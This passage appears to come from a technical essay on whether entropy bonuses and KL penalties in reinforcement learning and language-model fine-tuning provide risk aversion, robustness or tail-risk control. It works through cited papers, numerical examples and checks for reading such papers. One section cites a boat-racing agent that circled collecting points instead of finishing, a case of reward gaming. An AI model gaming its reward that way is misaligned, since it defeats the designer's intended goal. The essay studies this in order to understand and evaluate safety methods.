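The training method now matters too. Suppose a developer collects complete runs from the reference model, weights each by exp(G/α), and trains the model to imitate them. For a model that only writes text, this produces the same policy as the KL-regularized objective. In the database example, the resulting agent runs the update 88% of the time, because the runs that ended in disaster have almost no weight. If the possible loss grew to 10,000, the KL-regularized agent would stop running the update, but the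 imitating agent would still run it 88% of the time. The imitating agent's policy is the risk-seeking policy with θ = −1/α.

The limit on rare outputs still holds when the model uses tools, and it covers results as well as actions. If the reference model deletes the database in one run in a million, a tuned model within a total divergence of 6.4 deletes it in at most 51% of runs. But the total includes every step, so an agent that makes 50 tool calls reaches 6.4 with an average of 0.13 per call. CVaR training can also help more here than in pure text generation, since even an ideal policy can't remove all the chance from the results. The fine-tuning experiments with CVaR and spectral weights scored single responses, so they don't show how well these methods work for agents that use tools.

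## Which safety claims rest on the confusion?

Five safety claims credit an entropy bonus or a KL penalty with protection that it does not provide in general:

1. MaxEnt policies are robust, so they are safe against bad luck.
2. The entropy temperature sets risk aversion.
3. Robustness to reward changes protects against badly specified rewards.
4. A KL penalty controls tail risk.
5. Guarantees proved for exponential utility also cover soft actor-critic and KL-regularized training.

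Each claim has a narrower version that is true. Published papers mostly state that version, and readers extend it to the broader claim. One exception is a published derivation that wrongly treats MaxEnt as a special case of entropic risk.

### A correct duality and a mistaken special case

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) correctly describes "a duality connection between KL- and entropy-regularized objectives and entropic risk measures". The connection is the Gibbs identity, which expresses the entropic risk of a gamble as a best or worst case over altered odds. The identity does not imply that a policy good for one objective is good for the other.

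The same paper then calls the MaxEnt objective "a special case" of its exponential objective. The derivation takes a negative θ and rewrites the certainty equivalent of the return as the maximum, over altered distributions ρ, of

E_ρ[G] − α KL(ρ ‖ p)

where α = −1/θ and p is the distribution of complete runs under the current policy. Noorani and colleagues next assume that p is uniform. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution is a constant minus the entropy, so what remains is E_ρ[G] + αH(ρ), which they identify with MaxEnt.

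The assumption removes what the agent is supposed to optimize, because p depends on the policy. H(ρ) is also the wrong entropy, because it counts the environment's randomness as well as the randomness in the agent's actions. Since a run includes chance events that the policy doesn't control, the best ρ may be a distribution that no policy can produce.

The earlier choice between a sure payment of 1 and a fair gamble between 3 and −1 shows the difference. Its three possible runs are the sure payment, a win and a loss. At α = 1, the best ρ gives them probabilities of 11.7%, 86.7% and 1.6%, for a total of 3.14. No agent can achieve these probabilities, because a fair gamble makes wins and losses equally likely. The MaxEnt agent gambles half the time and has a soft value of 1.69.

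Ito and Kashima criticized this derivation in 2024. They say it assumes that costs follow a uniform distribution, and object that "this assumption is not satisfied in general". The assumption concerns the probabilities of runs, not their costs, but the objection still applies because any policy that has learned something makes some runs more likely than others. Noorani and colleagues themselves call the assumption heuristic.

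The derivation does work in one case, when the environment is deterministic and a fixed random policy makes every run equally likely. The MaxEnt value then equals, up to a constant, the certainty equivalent that a risk-seeking agent would assign to that random policy's return. We can't infer the trained agent's attitude to risk from this.

A different mix of the two vocabularies comes from distributional reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns the whole distribution of its return instead of only the average. *Interpreting Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) splits that distribution into a spike at the mean and a remainder. It shows that the training loss then has a separate term for the remainder, which the paper calls "risk-sensitive entropy regularization". This term is a cross-entropy, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts draws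 from another. It compares two distributions of returns, so it is neither policy entropy nor entropic risk.

Sun and colleagues use "risk-sensitive" for anything that depends on more than the mean. They acknowledge that their agent chooses the action with the highest average return, which makes it risk-neutral in the usual sense and indifferent between the sure payment and the fair gamble. The term is accurate under their definition, but a reader looking for cautious agents could easily misunderstand it.

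### Robustness and bad luck

The abstract of Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper comes close to the first claim. They write that their results suggest MaxEnt is "robust to certain disturbances, without requiring any additional modifications". They then define these disturbances as changes to the rewards or the transition probabilities. They do not claim that MaxEnt protects against bad luck, so that part of the claim is an inference.

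The inference is easy to draw because they also explain that a random policy injects noise into its actions during training, which prepares it for disturbances. But preparing for a changed environment is different from avoiding unlucky episodes in an unchanged one. MaxEnt averages over lucky and unlucky episodes, and Ashlag and colleagues proved that an entropy bonus can make the worst episodes arbitrarily worse.

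Some work on safe learning handles safety separately from the entropy bonus. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) describes diverse behavior as a common way to improve robustness. For safety, it uses a version of soft actor-critic that adds a second network to estimate future safety costs and a separate weight for those costs. Neither addition would be necessary if the entropy bonus were enough to keep the agent safe.

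*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) provides the best support for a narrower claim. It covers deterministic environments with failure states and a penalty for entering them. Near a failure state, fewer actions are safe, so an agent that avoids failure can't randomize as much and collects a smaller entropy bonus. The bonus therefore draws the agent toward states with many safe actions. After training, the researchers remove the policy's randomness by always taking its most probable action.

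In one experiment, an agent earned reward for leaning a simulated pendulum toward an angle that its motor was too weak to hold, and received a penalty of 90 if the pendulum fell past horizontal. Agents trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright. Massiani and colleagues then ran 100 episodes at each setting, adding random errors to the actions that the agents had not experienced in training. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood larger errors. Higher temperatures also made a one-legged hopping robot more robust, but it moved more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still.

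An entropy bonus can protect against one kind of bad luck, random errors in the agent's own actions, if the designer also penalizes failure. The evidence is experimental, as Massiani and colleagues leave a formal account of the robustness to future work. The mechanism depends on the number of safe actions, so it gives no reason to expect protection from a gust of wind that strikes where the agent has many safe actions. To support the broader claim that an entropy bonus protects against bad luck in general, researchers would need to test dangers of this second kind and report the average return over the worst 1% of episodes.

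### Temperature and risk aversion

Massiani and colleagues also call the temperature "a tunable robustness parameter" when there are constraints. That description fits their results, but calling it a risk-aversion parameter would overstate them. Raising the temperature moves the agent's most probable path away from danger, but it also makes a stochastic policy take dangerous actions more often.

Suppose one action is safe and earns a reward of 0, and the other causes a failure with a penalty of 10. A MaxEnt agent chooses the unsafe action 0.005% of the time at temperature α = 1, 12% at α = 5 and 27% at α = 10. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid with a cliff, where a high enough temperature overcame any fixed penalty. They also proved that, at any given temperature, a large enough penalty can reduce the probability of each unsafe action below any chosen level, though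 never to zero.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "temperature". *Risk-Sensitive RL Using Sampling-Based Expectation-Maximization* (Noorani, Baras and Johansson, 2023) uses it for a quantity that equals −1/θ in our notation. The table compares the two meanings.

| Value of the "temperature" | In their risk-sensitive objective | In MaxEnt |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Risk-averse | Penalizes random actions |
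| Positive | Risk-seeking | Rewards random actions |
| Approaching zero from above | Extremely risk-seeking | Ordinary expected return |
| Very large | Ordinary expected return | Nearly uniform random actions |

A reader who applied that definition to soft actor-critic would wrongly conclude that it is risk-seeking at every setting, and one who took "temperature" to mean caution would wrongly conclude that it is risk-averse. The MaxEnt agent values a gamble at its average, whatever the temperature.

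In many implementations, the designer does not choose the temperature. *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the algorithm adjusts the temperature during training to keep the policy entropy near a target. If a programmer multiplied every reward by ten, the algorithm would need a temperature ten times higher to keep the same policy. Because the policy would be the same, the higher temperature could not mean that the agent had become more cautious.

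Papers that use both parameters use them for different purposes. *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* controls exploration with the entropy coefficient, or temperature, and risk with a separate parameter. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (2024) compares the temperature to a learning rate. A higher temperature gives the agent more varied data and speeds up learning, but the data are noisier and the agent receives less reward while it learns.

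The second claim is correct only in that the temperature sets how much reward an agent will give up for randomness and, with a large enough failure penalty, can also set how far the agent's most probable path stays from failure. To show that the temperature sets risk aversion, we would need to see the agent move away from gambles with the same average but a wider spread as the temperature rose. In the numerical tests, the ideal MaxEnt policy did not do this.

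### Reward robustness and badly specified rewards

Eysenbach and Levine write that MaxEnt is "robust to some degree of misspecification in the reward function". They suggest that this may be useful when an agent learns its reward function from data or a designer specifies it badly. For bad specification they cite, among other sources, a 2016 OpenAI post about a boat-racing game in which the agent went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race.

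The theorem is correct, but to apply it to the boat we would have to show that the reward the designer intended is in the robust set. Suppose the faulty reward gives 10 for circling and 5 for finishing, when circling is actually worth 0. At α = 1, the MaxEnt agent circles 99.3% of the time.

Under the KL version of the theorem with a uniform reference policy, the reward for one of two actions can fall by at most 0.69α. Allowing a fall of 10 therefore requires a temperature above 14.4, and at that temperature the agent still circles 59% of the time. Even then, the robust set includes the true reward only if the designer also greatly underestimated the value of finishing. If the designer's value of 5 was right, the set excludes the true reward at every temperature.

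The boat's problem is typical of badly specified rewards, where the agent finds the one behavior the designer overrated. The theorem is more useful when a designer can list the plausible reward functions in advance, as Eysenbach and Levine did on small problems.

Their larger experiments do not settle whether MaxEnt helps with real mistakes, because they scored policies on the worst-case reward defined by the theorem. A better test would train agents at several temperatures on a reward with a known flaw and score them on the intended reward. It would also include an agent with a limit on how often it can take any one action, since an entropy bonus might help only by preventing the agent from fully exploiting the flaw.

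### KL penalties and tail risk

The usual explanations of the KL penalty do not mention tail risk. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces the penalty because, without it, "the policy may exploit reward-model errors". Kwa and colleagues say the penalty can prevent unstable behavior or overfitting to the reward model. The claim that the penalty controls tail risk is an inference, probably made because it discourages unlikely outputs.

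*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the policy is penalized for increasing the probability of responses that were unlikely under the reference policy. But this penalty can be small even when a rare harm becomes much more likely. Raising the probability of one harmful response from one in a million to one in a thousand adds only about 0.006 to the KL divergence, nearly the same as raising the share of polite responses from 50% to 55%, which adds about 0.005.

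The penalty also does not depend on how bad a response is, whereas a tail-risk objective such as CVaR gives more weight to bad results, provided the score reflects the harm.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty "a last-resort hedge". The penalty limits how far a policy can move in pursuit of a faulty score but does not correct the score. The paper also points out that some developers no longer use the penalty. Their models lack even this limited protection. In 2025, Hu and colleagues trained reasoning models with rule-based rewards and no KL penalty. The same year, Yu and colleagues removed the penalty from a similar method, arguing that a model may need to move far from its starting point to reason better.

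A response with zero probability under the reference policy is still strictly guaranteed to keep zero probability, as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes. But a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so this guarantee helps only if developers block some outputs completely. Developers can get stronger limits by clipping the scores or using a Rényi penalty, which Zhang and colleagues showed can bound the rise in the mean score even with heavy-tailed rewards.

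To show that a particular KL penalty controls a rare harm, developers would have to measure how often the harm occurs before and after fine-tuning. If they see no harmful outputs, they need about three million independent samples to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

### Guarantees for exponential utility

Noorani and colleagues do prove a useful guarantee for risk-averse policies. Suppose the return never exceeds G_max, the policy's certainty equivalent at some positive θ is C, and the environment changes so that the KL divergence of the new distribution of runs from the old one is at most ε. The average return is then at least C − ε/θ. It follows that the chance of a return of ξ or less is at most

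(G_max − C + ε/θ) / (G_max − ξ)

for any ξ below G_max. If returns never exceed 100, C is 90 at θ = 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the average return after the change is at least 85. The chance of a return of zero or less is at most 15%.

The same paper's argument that MaxEnt is a special case does not extend this guarantee to soft actor-critic, though a reader might assume it does. The paper doesn't claim that the guarantee applies there. The guarantee requires a positive θ, while the special-case argument uses a negative one, for risk seeking, so the argument would not transfer the guarantee even if its uniform assumption were true.

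In the two-weight problem of Bhole and colleagues, the protection comes from planning against an imaginary opponent who alters the transitions. Ordinary MaxEnt and KL-regularized training have no such opponent. They yield the same policy as the two-weight problem when the environment is deterministic, but such an environment contains no risk to guard against.

Ito and Kashima, who proved the most detailed equivalence between the two objectives, write that robustness in the regularized case "has not yet been established theoretically", and give this as the reason for their pendulum experiment. They also point out that the theory behind *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts* is valid only when the agent is almost risk-neutral. Adding a risk parameter to soft actor-critic is therefore not enough to transfer the guarantees either.

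A developer could still use the guarantee with an agent trained by soft actor-critic, because the proof depends on the policy's certainty equivalent, C, and not on how the policy was trained. The developer would estimate C from the agent's returns and apply the bound. The bound would hold even though the training had done nothing in particular to make C high.

C is hard to estimate. Suppose an agent appears to have a certainty equivalent of 90 at θ = 0.1, but one episode in 10,000 ends with a return of −100. The true certainty equivalent is about −8. A test of 1,000 episodes would have a 90% chance of missing the disaster. The bound also fails if the changed environment allows an outcome that was previously impossible, because the KL divergence is then infinite.

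Noorani and colleagues trained agents to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart, then tested them on lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. Agents with θ = 0.1 and agents with θ = −0.1 both learned faster than ordinary agents and coped better with the new lengths. Since risk aversion and risk seeking both helped, the experiments do not show that caution made the agents robust. The improvement probably came from a change in how the agents learned. Noorani and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the risk-seeking agents, noting that the learning rate and chance during exploration can affect the result.

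### How to read a paper on either objective

Four checks are usually enough to tell which kind of claim a paper supports:

1. Find the distribution inside the exponential. It may cover actions, next states, complete runs, returns or the agent's beliefs.
2. Check the sign by asking whether the exponential is largest for good outcomes or bad ones. If it averages over chance events, an exponential that is largest for bad outcomes means risk aversion, whatever letters the paper uses and whether it counts rewards or costs.
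3. Ask who chooses the distribution. An agent that reweights its own actions really does change their probabilities. An imaginary ally or adversary changes only how the agent values chance events.
4. Look at what the tests varied. A new pole length, an error in the reward and an unlucky coin toss are different problems, and success on one is weak evidence about the others. If the paper reports both signs of the risk parameter, check whether they had opposite effects.

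The table applies these checks to four of the papers.

| Paper | Inside the exponential | Largest for | Who reweights it | What the tests varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and Levine (soft value) | Values of actions | Good outcomes | The agent | Obstacles, positions, masses and rewards |
| Massiani and colleagues | Values of actions | Good outcomes | The agent | Random errors in actions |
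| Noorani and colleagues | Returns of complete runs | Bad outcomes if θ > 0, good if θ < 0 | An imaginary adversary or ally | Pole length |
| Ito and Kashima | Costs of complete runs, adjusted for unlikely actions | Bad outcomes if θ > 0, good if θ < 0 | The agent for actions, an imaginary adversary or ally for next states | Pendulum length |

None of these tests widened the spread of chance outcomes while keeping their average fixed. Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco did this in 2025 by adding random rewards with a mean of zero, so their experiment is better evidence about attitudes to risk.
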